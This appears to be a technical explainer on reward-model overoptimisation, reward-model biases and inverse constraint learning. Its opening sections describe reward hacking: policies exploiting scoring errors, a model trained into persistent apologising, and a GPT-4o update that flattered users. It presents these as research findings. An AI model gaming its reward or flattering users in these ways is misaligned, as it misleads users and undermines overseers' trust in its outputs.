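If training pushes a policy too hard towards high scores, the predicted score can keep rising while true quality falls. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates this with three possible answers. Their true qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and the original model gives them with probabilities of 49, 49 and 2 per cent. The reward model overrates the rare bad answer. If we suppose that it scores the three answers 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64, the formula above gives these results:

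| Weight β | Share of the bad answer | Average score | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| 0.05 | 23% | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| 0.02 | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

The correlation between score and quality is 0.82 on the original model's answers, so a test on those answers would have found nothing alarming. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) reports a real example of a reward model that accidentally learned to give high scores to apologies. The policy apologised persistently, and training collapsed.

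Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect. Since it would have cost too much to ask people for enough judgements, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in their place. It labelled pairs of answers, and smaller reward models learned from those labels. Gao and colleagues then optimised against the smaller models and checked the results with the gold one. One way they did this was best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. The gold score followed

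$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta' d),\qquad d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

The constants α and β′ depend on the reward model. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β′) and then declines. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it still held at n = 60,000. With reinforcement learning, the gold score also rose and then fell, but the formula included a logarithm. Larger reward models and more comparisons both improved gold scores, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

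In the same experiments, the penalty on moving away from the original model only had the same effect as stopping training early. It did not raise the gold score at any given distance from the original model, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

Random error alone would not explain the decline. If the score is true quality plus independent noise, and both follow a bell curve with the same spread, each extra point of score brings half a point of quality on average. For quality to fall, the errors must be concentrated in the answers that optimisation favours, or follow a distribution other than a bell curve. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that an imperfect reward model need not cause any decline. For example, a model that overrates every answer by the same amount does no harm.

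### How accurate are current reward models?

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 100 reward models, mostly by having them pick the best of four answers, a task on which guessing would score 25 per cent. The best model averaged 84 per cent. It scored 98 per cent on recognising answers that stayed on topic and 97 per cent on safety, but only 66 per cent on judging whether answers followed precise instructions, such as avoiding the letter u.

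These scores predicted performance in best-of-n sampling well, with a correlation of 0.87 between the benchmark score and the quality of the selected answers across 113 reward models. They did not predict the results of reinforcement learning well, since reward models with scores anywhere from 50 to 69 led to about equally good language models. Some of the top scorers did badly because they had been built from a different starting model than the one they were used to train.

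*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial explanation. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but training also depends on the gaps between them. A reward model that gives 0.501 to every good answer and 0.500 to every bad one ranks them perfectly but provides almost nothing to learn from. Razin and colleagues proved that the time needed to improve grows at least as fast as the variance of the scores to the power −1/3, so a thousandfold drop in variance raises this lower bound tenfold. The variance is calculated over answers the language model is likely to give, so a reward model can suit one language model and not another.

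More data helps slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the gold-model experiment with a judge of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They derived a rule for the best achievable improvement in quality, which grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\;K)}$$

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted divergence from the original model. If the rule held exactly, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would increase the improvement by only about 40 per cent. It also suggests that developers should let K grow with the logarithm of M, since a larger K risks over-optimisation. The square root of log M fitted the results very well, although for the smallest reward models plain log M fitted about equally well. As in the 2022 study, a model supplied all the judgements, so neither experiment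 tests how human raters' own mistakes affect the result.

### Repairing one bias at a time

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, including the one at the top of Malik and colleagues' table, on questions that each could answer correctly, after adding a wrong suggestion from the user. The top model favoured the user's wrong answer 31 per cent of the time, and the others between 24 and 63 per cent. All five also penalised answers that expressed doubt. When a correct answer began with a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure", their accuracy fell by 22.6 per cent on average.

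Past corrections have also introduced biases. An older model in the study gave higher scores to long answers. Developers of several newer models had curated their data to remove that preference, and some of these models now penalise length so much that a short wrong answer can score higher than a long correct one.

Fein and colleagues propose a repair that does not need retraining. They average the reward model's internal activations over wordy correct answers, subtract the average over concise ones, and remove the resulting direction from the activations before the model computes its score. In the older model, this cut the correlation between length and score from 0.61 to 0.07. Average accuracy on *RewardBench 2* fell by less than one point. The same approach reduced the penalty for expressing doubt, but it could not reduce agreement with users' wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement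 with right ones or causing other problems.

Fixing one problem can also cause another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model with a penalty on length. Its answers became shorter, as intended, but also overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty was responsible.

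Testing the repaired reward model on a fixed set of answers would not reveal this. Lamparth and colleagues proved that a repair that succeeds, one that shifts the bias and one that overcorrects can all produce identical results on such a set, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. The difference appears only in the answers a policy gives after optimising against the repaired model. The researchers recommend testing those answers for several biases at once. They also found that none of 30 published repairs came with enough evidence to show that a bias was gone.

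Another remedy is to keep collecting judgements as the policy changes. Christiano and colleagues found this essential in some tasks. When they collected comparisons only at the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, so it kept up endless rallies. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), retraining reward models on fresh feedback slows over-optimisation, but each round helps less than the one before.

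### From writing a formula to choosing data

With a learned reward model, the designer does not have to write a formula for a good backflip or a helpful answer. The result depends instead on which behaviour the data cover and where the fitted model is wrong.

The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the difference in score between the two clips in each pair. If no clip shows the delivery car near a cyclist, the comparisons contain no direct evidence about cyclists, and the network's score for passing one closely is an extrapolation. The comparisons also do not cover what raters cannot see. The standard robotics tasks penalise large motor forces, but Christiano and colleagues removed that penalty because raters could not see the forces.

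Errors are also harder to find in a learned reward model than in a reward written by hand. Anyone can add up the four numbers in a participant's reward from Booth and colleagues' study and see that the agent will never eat. Developers cannot check a reward model with 8 billion parameters this way, so they have to look for mistakes by testing the model and the policies trained on it.

Designers must also still make some decisions about how much weight to give each reward signal. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In a passage quoted in Futurism's *Flattening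 Flattery*, OpenAI said its changes had weakened the influence of its primary reward signal.

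## How is a constraint model learned from people?

If drivers regularly take a longer route when a shorter one is available, something probably rules out the shorter one. Most methods for learning constraints rely on this inference. They start with the nominal reward (the simple, known reward for the task), compute what an agent would do if only that reward mattered, and search for a constraint that explains why the demonstrator acted differently.

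### From a detour to a ban

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this inference into a calculation. They start from the maximum entropy model, in which the probability of a trajectory grows exponentially with its reward, and add a set C of forbidden states and actions. The probability of N demonstrations is then

$$P(\tau_1,\dots,\tau_N\mid C)=\prod_{i=1}^{N}\frac{e^{R(\tau_i)}\;\mathbf{1}[\tau_i\text{ obeys }C]}{Z(C)}$$

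R(τ) is the known reward of a trajectory, **1** equals one if the trajectory obeys C and zero otherwise, and Z(C) is the sum of e^R(τ) over all trajectories that obey C. If a new ban rules out a demonstration, the whole product drops to zero. Otherwise the ban only makes Z(C) smaller, which makes the demonstrations more likely. The best single ban therefore removes the most probability without ruling out anything the demonstrators did.

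Suppose the delivery car can reach a customer by three routes with rewards of −2, −3 and −4, and we have three recordings of human drivers, who all took the second route:

| Forbidden | Chance that a driver takes the second route | Chance that all three do |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.24 | 0.015 |
| First route | 0.73 | 0.39 |
| Third route | 0.27 | 0.019 |
| First and third routes | 1 | 1 |

A ban on the first route explains most of the behaviour, because without it the drivers would have passed up the best route three times in a row. A ban on the third route explains very little, since few drivers would take it anyway. Yet the demonstrations are most likely when both routes are forbidden, because forbidding something that nobody did can never make them less likely. A learner that only maximised likelihood would therefore forbid everything it had not seen.

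### When to stop adding bans

Scobee and Sastry's algorithm adds one constraint at a time, each forbidding a single state, action or feature, such as driving on grass. In each round, it calculates what share of trajectories would include each candidate state, action or feature, forbids the most common one that appears in no demonstration, and recalculates the shares. Checking every combination would take too long, since even 30 candidates have about a billion combinations. This greedy method may miss the best set, but Scobee and Sastry proved that the chosen constraints always remove at least 63 per cent of the probability that the best set of the same size would remove.

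The algorithm stops when a new ban no longer brings the model's predictions much closer to the demonstrations, as measured by KL divergence. In the example, this divergence is 1.41 with no ban, 0.31 with the first route forbidden and 0 with both forbidden, so the first ban lowers it by about 1.1 and the second by 0.31. With a threshold of 0.5, the algorithm would stop after the first ban. With a threshold of 0.1, which Scobee and Sastry used for their main results, it would also forbid the third route.

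The stopping rule uses the KL divergence because it does not depend on the number of demonstrations. The drawback is that the rule treats three recordings and thirty alike, even though three are weak evidence that the third route is closed. If that route were open, three drivers would still all take the second one 39 per cent of the time, while thirty would do so less than once in 10,000 times. In a simulated grid world, a larger share of the inferred bans was false when there were few demonstrations or the threshold was low.

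The algorithm can also miss a real constraint. In the grid world, the goal was at the bottom right, and one true constraint banned moving diagonally up and to the left. The algorithm did not find this constraint because an agent heading for that goal would hardly ever make such a move.

### People walking round an obstacle

Scobee and Sastry also tested the algorithm on 16 volunteers who walked past an obstacle on the floor. They first applied inverse reinforcement learning to recordings of people crossing the empty space, which gave a nominal reward that favours short paths. They then divided the floor into one-foot squares and ran the algorithm on the paths round the obstacle.

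The method correctly inferred forbidden squares in the middle of the floor. It did not mark every square that the obstacle covered, though the marked squares made people unlikely to visit the others. It also marked three free squares as forbidden. Lowering the threshold would have found more of the obstacle, at the risk of marking more free squares.

The method requires every demonstration to obey the constraint. If one volunteer had stepped over a corner of the obstacle, the algorithm could not have marked that corner as forbidden, even if the other 15 had avoided it. The method also needs a list of every state and the effect of every action, which is feasible for squares on a floor but not for a robot whose joints can take any angle.

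### A neural network instead of a list

Anwar and colleagues removed the need for a list by training a neural network, ζ(s,a), to output a number close to 1 if an action is permitted in a state and close to 0 if it is forbidden. The score of a whole trajectory, ζ(τ), is the product of the scores of its steps, so a single forbidden step brings it close to zero. Training alternates between two stages:

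1. An agent learns to maximise the nominal reward, while a Lagrange multiplier keeps its expected cost, 1 − ζ(τ), below a very small limit.
2. The algorithm compares the agent's trajectories with the demonstrations and adjusts the network in the direction

$$\text{average over demonstrations of }\nabla\log\zeta(\tau)\;-\;\text{average over the agent's trajectories of }\nabla\log\zeta(\tau)$$

The first term raises the score of steps the demonstrators took, and the second lowers the score of steps the agent took. The terms cancel where the agent behaves like the demonstrators.

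In the example with three routes, the agent initially takes the first route on 67 per cent of trips and the third on 9 per cent, so the score of the first route falls much faster. But once the first route is closed, the agent takes the third on 27 per cent of trips, and its score starts to fall too. To counter this, Anwar and colleagues add a term that rewards scores close to 1, so the network forbids something only if doing so improves the fit enough. The weight of this term serves the same purpose as Scobee and Sastry's threshold, and a person has to choose it.

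Training a new agent after every adjustment would be slow, so the algorithm reuses trajectories from an older agent and weights each step by the ratio of its new score to its old one. It trains a new agent when the scores have changed too much. Removing either the weighting or the check for large score changes made the results worse.

One experiment is a small version of the boat-race problem. A car on a rectangular track earns 3 points each time it drives onto a marked tile. Its designer wants it to drive laps, but it can earn more by moving back and forth on one tile. After learning from a demonstrator that drove laps, the car drove laps too. The method also matched the demonstrator's performance with the two simulated robots that must not go too far backwards. One is a two-legged "half-cheetah", and the other is a four-legged "ant" whose state consists of 113 numbers.

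Anwar and colleagues compared their method with two simpler ones. The first, an ordinary classifier trained to distinguish demonstrations from the behaviour of an agent that ignores constraints, did much worse than their method. The second did as well as theirs. It was based on generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), in which a network learns to distinguish the agent's behaviour from the expert's while the agent learns to make the two harder to distinguish.

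### Moving a constraint to another robot

The comparison changed when Anwar and colleagues gave the constraints learned with the ant to two different robots, a simple point-shaped robot rewarded for moving in a circle and an ant with two disabled legs. Many constraints belong to the environment rather than to one agent, as a speed limit applies to both cars and lorries, so a correctly learned constraint should still work for a different robot.

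Only the new method's constraint let both robots perform as well as an expert. With the constraints from the other two methods, the robots never broke the rule, but they earned even less reward than robots that ignored it, even though those robots' episodes ended when they broke it. Anwar and colleagues conclude that the constraints from these two methods were too restrictive.

Matching the demonstrator on the original task is weak evidence that a method has found the constraint, because a network that forbids everything except the demonstrator's exact behaviour would also pass that test.

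### Why several tasks help

A learner trained on only one task has little evidence about places people have no reason to visit during that task. If every recording of the delivery car runs from the depot to the hospital, a cautious learner might forbid most other streets in town. Recordings of trips to the school and the station would show that some of those streets are allowed.

Kim, Swamy and colleagues, in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (2023), developed this idea. Their motivating example is a kitchen robot that should not break plates, whether it is making toast or washing up. They describe constraint learning as a game between two players. The policy player looks for the policy π with the highest reward that obeys the current constraint. The constraint player then looks for a cost function c that makes the policy look as bad as possible compared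 with the expert's policy π_E:

$$\max_{c}\;\bigl[J_c(\pi)-J_c(\pi_E)\bigr]$$

With one task, the policy's cost may not exceed the expert's. Kim and colleagues proved that some constraint found during the game then leads to a policy that earns at least as much reward as the expert and is almost as safe under the true constraint. The gap in safety shrinks towards zero as the players take more turns. The proof assumes that the true cost function is among the candidates, but the learner need not identify it, and the expert need not be optimal.

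This guarantee covers only the demonstrated task. Many algorithms encourage the agent to act somewhat randomly, so it has some chance of visiting any state it can reach. The constraint player can then gain by forbidding every state the expert did not visit, but such a constraint would be of little use for a new task.

In the multi-task version, each task has its own reward and policy player, but all the policies have to obey the same constraint. The constraint player adds up the differences in cost over all tasks, so it gains little from forbidding a state that the expert in any one task visits often.

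Identifying the constraint exactly would take an unrealistic amount of data. Kim and colleagues' condition for this requires as many different expert policies as there are state-action pairs, which is 400 for a grid of 100 squares with four possible moves. The constraint must also prevent each expert from earning more reward. It is easier to guarantee only that the agent will be approximately as safe as the experts on average, provided new tasks come from the same distribution as the old ones. The number of tasks needed for this grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate constraints, so going from a thousand candidates to a million would roughly double it.

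Kim and colleagues tested the method on ten tasks, each with its own goal, in a simulated maze where an ant-like robot can pass through the walls but is penalized for doing so. They divided the maze into 100 squares and checked which ones each learned constraint treated as wall. The constraint learned from a single task identified all the real walls but also marked 15 open squares as wall, enough to block more than half of the tasks. Averaging ten separately learned constraints produced 16 false walls, and forbidding any square that at least one of the ten forbade produced 33. The constraint trained on all ten tasks together classified every square correctly.

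The experts in this maze were agents trained with the true constraint, and all their tasks shared the same walls. People may behave differently from task to task for reasons other than reward. For example, an ambulance driver and a parcel driver in the same town follow different rules, and a learner trained on recordings of both might classify driving through red lights as acceptable.

### A common benchmark

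Before *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, researchers had mostly tested their methods on their own tasks. The paper compared four methods on the same five simulated robots and two highway tasks. The highway tasks use recordings of real traffic on German motorways, divided into 3,041 short scenes. The agent controls one car, while the others move as they did in the recording. The demonstrations come from trained agents rather than the recorded drivers.

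The researchers added a speed limit of 40 metres per second in one task and a minimum distance of 20 metres between cars in the other. They chose limits that an agent would break if it did not know about them. The limits do not model safe driving, since a car travelling at 40 metres per second covers 20 metres in half a second.

Besides Anwar and colleagues' method and the two simpler ones, the benchmark includes a new method that learns a probability distribution over constraints instead of a single estimate. The agent has to obey every constraint sampled from this distribution, which makes it more cautious where the evidence is thin. The table shows the percentage of 100 test runs in which the trained agent broke the true constraint:

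| Task | Anwar and colleagues | Distribution over constraints | Based on GAIL | Ordinary classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 40 | 0 | 0 | 47 |
| Ant | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Pendulum | 73 | 39 | 100 | 58 |
| Walker | 19 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Swimmer | 88 | 59 | 42 | 84 |
| Highway, speed | 31 | 24 | 14 | 33 |
| Highway, distance | 41 | 31 | 19 | 33 |

No method was reliable. The GAIL-based method broke the highway limits least often, but it drove badly, with average rewards of −19 and −17, while the other methods scored between −1 and 5. Anwar and colleagues' method broke the half-cheetah's constraint in 40 per cent of runs, though it had matched the expert on a similar task in their own experiments. The benchmark changed some of the rewards, so the two results are not directly comparable, but they suggest performance depends heavily on the set-up.

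The researchers also tested imperfect demonstrations by having the demonstrators act at random some of the time, so that 20, 50 or 80 per cent of their trajectories broke the constraint. The agents violated the constraint more often as the share of bad demonstrations rose. Anwar and colleagues' method was the most robust of the four, though it too did much worse at 80 per cent. Small random disturbances to the robots' movements did little harm and sometimes helped by leading to stricter constraints.

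### Limits that hold on average

The methods of Scobee and Sastry and of Anwar and colleagues infer hard constraints, so they can get the constraint wrong when the real limit is soft. Suppose the operator wants the delivery car to use at most 3 units of energy per trip on average, and three recorded trips used 2, 2 and 5 units. A learner that assumes a hard limit must treat 5 units as acceptable on every trip.

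Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, describe what they believe is the first method for learning constraints of this kind. It keeps a collection Π of all the policies it has trained so far. In each round, it trains a policy under the current cost function and adds it to Π. It then looks for a new cost function that makes even the cheapest policy in Π as expensive as possible, while the expert's average cost stays within the threshold d:

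$$\max_{c}\;\min_{\pi\in\Pi}\;J_c(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi_E)\le d$$

Policies that earn more reward than the expert eventually exceed the cost threshold d, and the expert's policy remains. The designer can set d to any convenient number, because doubling both the cost function and the threshold leaves the same policies allowed.

Gaurav and colleagues proved that this procedure arrives at the expert's behaviour when exactly one policy earns the expert's reward. Their practical version replaces the search for the lowest-cost policy with a weighted mixture of past policies, which is easier to compute but has no such guarantee. It also gives less weight to trajectories that resemble the expert's, because otherwise the algorithm would raise and lower the cost of the same behaviour at once.

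On four small simulated tasks, the mean squared error between the learned and true cost functions was 0.02 to 0.08 for Gaurav and colleagues' method, compared with 0.11 to 0.27 for Anwar and colleagues' older method. Gaurav and colleagues mostly used the published settings for the older method and acknowledge that it may need more careful tuning for each task. Their own method probably takes longer to train, and it can learn only one constraint at a time.

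### Labels for whole trajectories

Demonstrations must come from someone who does the task well and safely. Low and Kumar instead use trajectories of any quality, each labeled safe or unsafe. The difficulty is working out which steps made a trajectory unsafe.

One approach learns a cost for each step and a total budget, and predicts that a trajectory is unsafe if its total cost exceeds the budget. But many combinations of costs and budget fit the labels equally well, because adding the same number to the total cost and the budget does not change the prediction. The zero point of a reward model is arbitrary for a similar reason. When Low and Kumar tried learning the costs and budget this way, the agents were unsafe in several tasks.

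Their preferred model expresses the probability that a trajectory is safe as a product with one factor per step:

$$P(\text{safe})=p_1\times p_2\times\dots\times p_T,\qquad 0\le p_t\le 1$$

If the steps of a trip have factors of 1, 0.95, 0.1 and 1, the model gives the trip a 9.5 per cent chance of being safe and attributes most of the risk to the third step. The cost of each step is the negative logarithm of its factor, which is 2.3 for the third step and 0.05 for the second. Since no factor can exceed 1, later good behaviour cannot make up for an unsafe step.

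The true rule allowed 25 unsafe steps per trajectory, and agents trained with this model stayed within that limit, on average, in all 12 simulated tasks. The model often assigned the highest cost around the step at which the total reached 25, though that step was no more dangerous than the earlier ones. A label for a whole trajectory shows when the limit was reached more clearly than which steps counted toward it.

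The method also needs many labels. In the eight tasks whose label counts appear in the main results, it used about 2,700 to 5,800 labelled trajectories during training, on top of those used to prepare the model beforehand. A script supplied the labels, but a person who spent one minute on each trajectory would need almost 100 hours to label 5,800.

### Rankings and interventions

A simple label does not distinguish a car that brushes a branch from one that hits a pedestrian. In *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models*, Papadimitriou and Brown (2024) have a person sort trajectories into ranked groups, such as good, bad and very bad. This is less work than comparing pairs, because sorting 30 trajectories into three groups of ten implies 300 pairwise comparisons.

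An ordinary comparison does not show how much better one trajectory is than another, so the person also states roughly how the gaps between groups compare. The method includes this in the Bradley-Terry model as a margin m:

$$P(i\succ j)=\frac{e^{\beta\bar r_i-m}}{e^{\beta\bar r_i-m}+e^{\beta\bar r_j}}$$

Here r̄ is a trajectory's average reward per step, including penalties for any constraints it breaks, and β measures how consistent the person's rankings are. Because m is subtracted, trajectory i has to lead by an extra m/β to reach the same probability, so the method infers a large penalty when the margin between two groups is large. In one test, the true penalties for entering two forbidden areas were 10 and 100, and a plain ranking of trajectories conveys that difference poorly.

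To find the penalties, the algorithm repeatedly adjusts one penalty slightly or switches one constraint on or off. It keeps changes that fit the rankings better and occasionally one that fits them worse. It never has to train a new agent, which is the slowest step in Anwar and colleagues' method. Papadimitriou and Brown report more accurate results than earlier methods, although trained agents supplied the trajectories.

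Another method learns only from occasional interventions by an expert. If a safety driver takes the wheel, that is strong evidence that something was about to go wrong, and the time of the intervention is known. But the driver may have reacted to a danger several seconds away, or have been too cautious. The absence of an intervention is weaker evidence, because the driver may not have noticed a problem.

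### Choosing which demonstrations to collect

The methods so far use whatever demonstrations are available. Qiu, Chiu and Chou (2025), in *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, let the learner choose the start and end points of new ones. Their approach comes from inverse optimal control, a field that developed partly in parallel with inverse reinforcement learning and relies on the mathematical conditions that an optimal decision has to satisfy. For a single decision x with reward r(x), where x is permitted if c(x) is at most zero, the conditions are

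$$\nabla r(x)=\lambda\,\nabla c(x),\qquad \lambda\ge 0,\qquad \lambda\,c(x)=0$$

Suppose a driver's reward rises by one point for each extra km/h, but the driver stays at exactly 50. The reward could still increase, so ∇r is not zero, and the first condition means λ is not zero either. The third condition then requires c(x) to be zero, so the limit must be 50 km/h. One such observation locates the limit precisely, whereas the methods based on reinforcement learning have to train many agents to find it.

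When a robot prefers short paths, a bend in its path reveals part of an obstacle's edge, while a straight path shows only that the space along it is free. Qiu and colleagues' algorithm keeps an estimate of the forbidden region and of its uncertainty at each point. It finds the most uncertain point on the estimated edge and picks a start and an end so that the shortest path between them should bend around that point.

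In a simulation of a quadcopter, the algorithm correctly classified 99.2 per cent of 27,000 test points as safe or unsafe, compared with 94.2 per cent when the start and end points were random. Most of the difference was near the edges of obstacles, where errors matter most. With three obstacles and a simpler vehicle, accuracy was at least 99.5 per cent, compared with 95 to 99 per cent for random points. The algorithm also did better than random choice in a test with a real robot arm and a physical obstacle.

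In the simulations, a program calculated an optimal path for each request. People guiding a robot between two points would take imperfect paths, and the algorithm could mistake an unnecessary bend for the edge of an obstacle.

### Learning without unsafe behaviour

In Anwar and colleagues' method, the agent learns what is forbidden by trying high-reward actions that the demonstrators avoided. This is harmless in a simulator, but a real car would have to drive dangerously for the algorithm to learn that it should not. Existing methods that learn from a fixed set of recordings avoid this, but they need some recordings that may contain violations. Methods like Qiu and colleagues' can learn from safe demonstrations alone, but they require an exact description of how the robot moves.

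*Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) combines the two approaches. Its method uses only the safe demonstrations to learn a model of how the robot moves, then uses that model to generate imaginary trajectories that stay close to a demonstration but earn more reward. Since the demonstrator could have earned that reward and did not, the method treats these trajectories as examples of forbidden behaviour. It trains a neural network on these examples and the demonstrations, requiring the demonstrations to satisfy approximate versions of the optimality conditions.

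In simulated robot control tasks, the method produced safer agents with less data than existing methods that learn from fixed recordings. However, it depends on the accuracy of the learned model of motion, which is trained only on safe behaviour. If the model wrongly predicts that a car can take a certain bend at 80 km/h, the method will infer a rule from the drivers' lower speed, even though the car would have left the road at 80 km/h.

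## Is a learned constraint more than a learned penalty?

Most algorithms that learn constraints are adapted from algorithms that learn rewards. A designer might therefore use ordinary inverse reinforcement learning to learn a penalty instead of a constraint, and subtract it from the task reward. This often works just as well in the task where the demonstrations come from. The two approaches differ more when the agent moves to a new task.

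### Reward models and constraint models compared

| | Reward model | Constraint model |
|---|---|---|
| **Unknown** | How good each behaviour is | Which behaviour is forbidden, or how costly it is |
| **Usually assumed known** | How people's choices depend on reward | The same, plus the task reward |
| **Data** | Demonstrations or comparisons | Mostly demonstrations, sometimes labels or rankings |
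| **Inner training problem** | With demonstrations, maximise the current reward | Maximise the task reward within the current constraint |
| **Ambiguity** | Many rewards fit, including zero everywhere | Many constraints fit, including a ban on everything not demonstrated |
| **Use** | The agent maximises it | The agent maximises a separate reward within it |

The main difference is that constraint methods usually take the task reward as given. Liu and colleagues explain that many combinations of reward and constraint can fit the same demonstrations, so researchers fix the reward to narrow the possibilities. For example, if a driver never uses a street, the street may be closed or the driver may dislike it, and a known reward rules out the second explanation. Recent papers still define the problem this way, including *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using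 Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025).

The data differ less. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026), for example, learns constraints from preferences, the usual data for reward models.

*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that does not require a known reward. Lindner and colleagues consider a known reward unrealistic for driving, because drivers have different routes and styles that nobody has written down. Suppose one driver averages 0.3 near misses per trip and another averages 0.1, and both are within an unknown legal limit. A car that copies one of them at random averages 0.2, so it is within the limit too. The method therefore allows any policy whose average features match some mixture of the demonstrators' averages. Lindner and colleagues proved that all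 these policies are safe if each cost is a weighted sum of the features, and that no larger set is guaranteed to be safe without further assumptions.

Kim and colleagues object that this forces the agent to replay what the experts did, so it may do very badly on a new task. How badly it does probably depends on the features. If they include speed and near misses but not the route, the car can match the experts' feature values on a road that none of them used.

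### Absorbing the multiplier into the cost

When the reward is known, constraint learning has three nested levels. Kim and colleagues' game, with the Lagrange multiplier λ written out, is

$$\max_{c}\;\max_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\min_{\pi}\;\bigl[J_{r-\lambda c}(\pi_E)-J_{r-\lambda c}(\pi)\bigr]$$

The innermost level trains the agent's policy π, the middle one adjusts λ, and the outer one picks the cost function c that most favours the expert's policy π_E. Each level depends on the others, which makes training slow and unstable.

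Hugessen and colleagues proved that the middle level is unnecessary if the class of cost functions is closed under positive scaling, meaning that whenever it contains c it also contains 2c, 0.1c and every other positive multiple. The problem then has the same best value as

$$\max_{c}\;\min_{\pi}\;\bigl[J_{r-c}(\pi_E)-J_{r-c}(\pi)\bigr]$$

The two-level and three-level problems have the same best value. The two-level problem is the three-level one with λ fixed at 1, so its best value cannot be higher. It cannot be lower either, because for any c and λ in the three-level problem, the function λc is also in the class and can serve as the cost in the two-level problem. For example, a cost of 1 with a multiplier of 1.5 has the same effect as a cost of 1.5 with no multiplier.

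The problem is then inverse reinforcement learning with part of the reward already known. The algorithm learns the rest as a penalty, jointly finding how large it is and where it applies.

Anwar and colleagues' network does not meet the condition, because its costs lie between 0 and 1, which excludes a cost of 1.5. Hugessen and colleagues replaced its output with one that can grow without limit, and added a term that keeps the cost of the demonstrated steps close to zero. A class of costs with no upper limit no longer satisfies the conditions for Kim and colleagues' safety guarantee, but Hugessen and colleagues reply that methods based on neural networks often fail to satisfy them anyway.

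### Testing the simpler method

Hugessen and colleagues tested the two-level method on the five simulated robots from the constraint inference benchmark, where most constraints forbid part of the track. They trained each method five times per robot and recorded how much reward the agent earned before its first violation and how many episodes contained a violation. They summarised each measure across all five robots with four statistics.

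The basic version earned about as much reward as Anwar and colleagues' method, or slightly more, and had significantly fewer violations on three of the four statistics. An improved version also earned significantly more reward on all four. Most of that improvement came from the term that keeps the cost of demonstrated steps low. The method needed little tuning, since the researchers adjusted only one learning rate for each robot.

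However, this comparison does not isolate the effect of removing the multiplier. The two-level method used a different reinforcement learning algorithm, and Anwar and colleagues' method performed poorly when Hugessen and colleagues ran it with the same algorithm. Results also varied widely between runs. On two of the five robots, the confidence intervals of the old and new methods overlapped on both measures. Hugessen and colleagues conclude only that some versions of inverse reinforcement learning can compete with constraint methods.

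They also tried the half-cheetah with 20, 50 or 80 per cent of the demonstrations breaking the constraint. Both methods almost eliminated violations. The two-level method earned more reward in all three cases, but the difference was significant only at 20 per cent.

*Lane-Following with Simple ICRL* later applied the method to a small robot car. The algorithm was given a reward for speed and learned from a scripted driver's demonstrations to penalise leaving the right-hand lane. On a large simulated loop, the car spent nearly twice as much time in its lane as one trained on speed alone. A car trained on a hand-written reward stayed in its lane even more, but it hardly drove anywhere because the reward for staying in lane outweighed the reward for moving. On a real robot, the trained policy made a few successful turns round a model town.

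### Where a fixed penalty fails

The theorem concerns the value of the training problem, and a fixed penalty can fail even in the original task if the constraint is soft. In the earlier example with a limit of 0.5 contacts per day, the best policy was to drive fast on 21 per cent of days. A penalty can make this mixture optimal only if fast and careful driving score the same, because otherwise the car would do better by always choosing the higher-scoring one. But if they score the same, driving fast every day is also optimal, and it causes four times as many contacts as the limit allows. Lindner and colleagues proved that in some tasks every reward that inverse reinforcement learning could infer has this problem.

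The survey by Liu and colleagues gives an example of failure in a new task. An agent can reach its goal by two paths. The shorter one is worth 10 points but passes through a forbidden state, and the other is worth 9. The expert always takes the second path. A constraint learner forbids the state, while a penalty learner has to subtract something more than 1 point for entering it, say 1.5. Both agents then behave like the expert. In a new task, the second path is worth only 8:

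| | Through the forbidden state, with penalty | Other path | Penalised agent | Constrained agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Original task** | 10 − 1.5 = 8.5 | 9 | avoids the state | avoids the state |
| **New task** | 10 − 1.5 = 8.5 | 8 | enters the state | avoids the state |

The expert's behaviour shows only that the penalty is greater than 1. A penalty of 5 would fit it equally well and would keep the agent out of the forbidden state in both tasks. A huge penalty would work almost like a ban, but *CSPO* warns that large penalty weights can make training noisier and agents overly cautious. It adds that the weight on a smooth penalty generally has to grow without bound to match a constraint exactly, and that a finite weight is enough only for certain penalties with a sharp corner at the constraint's limit.

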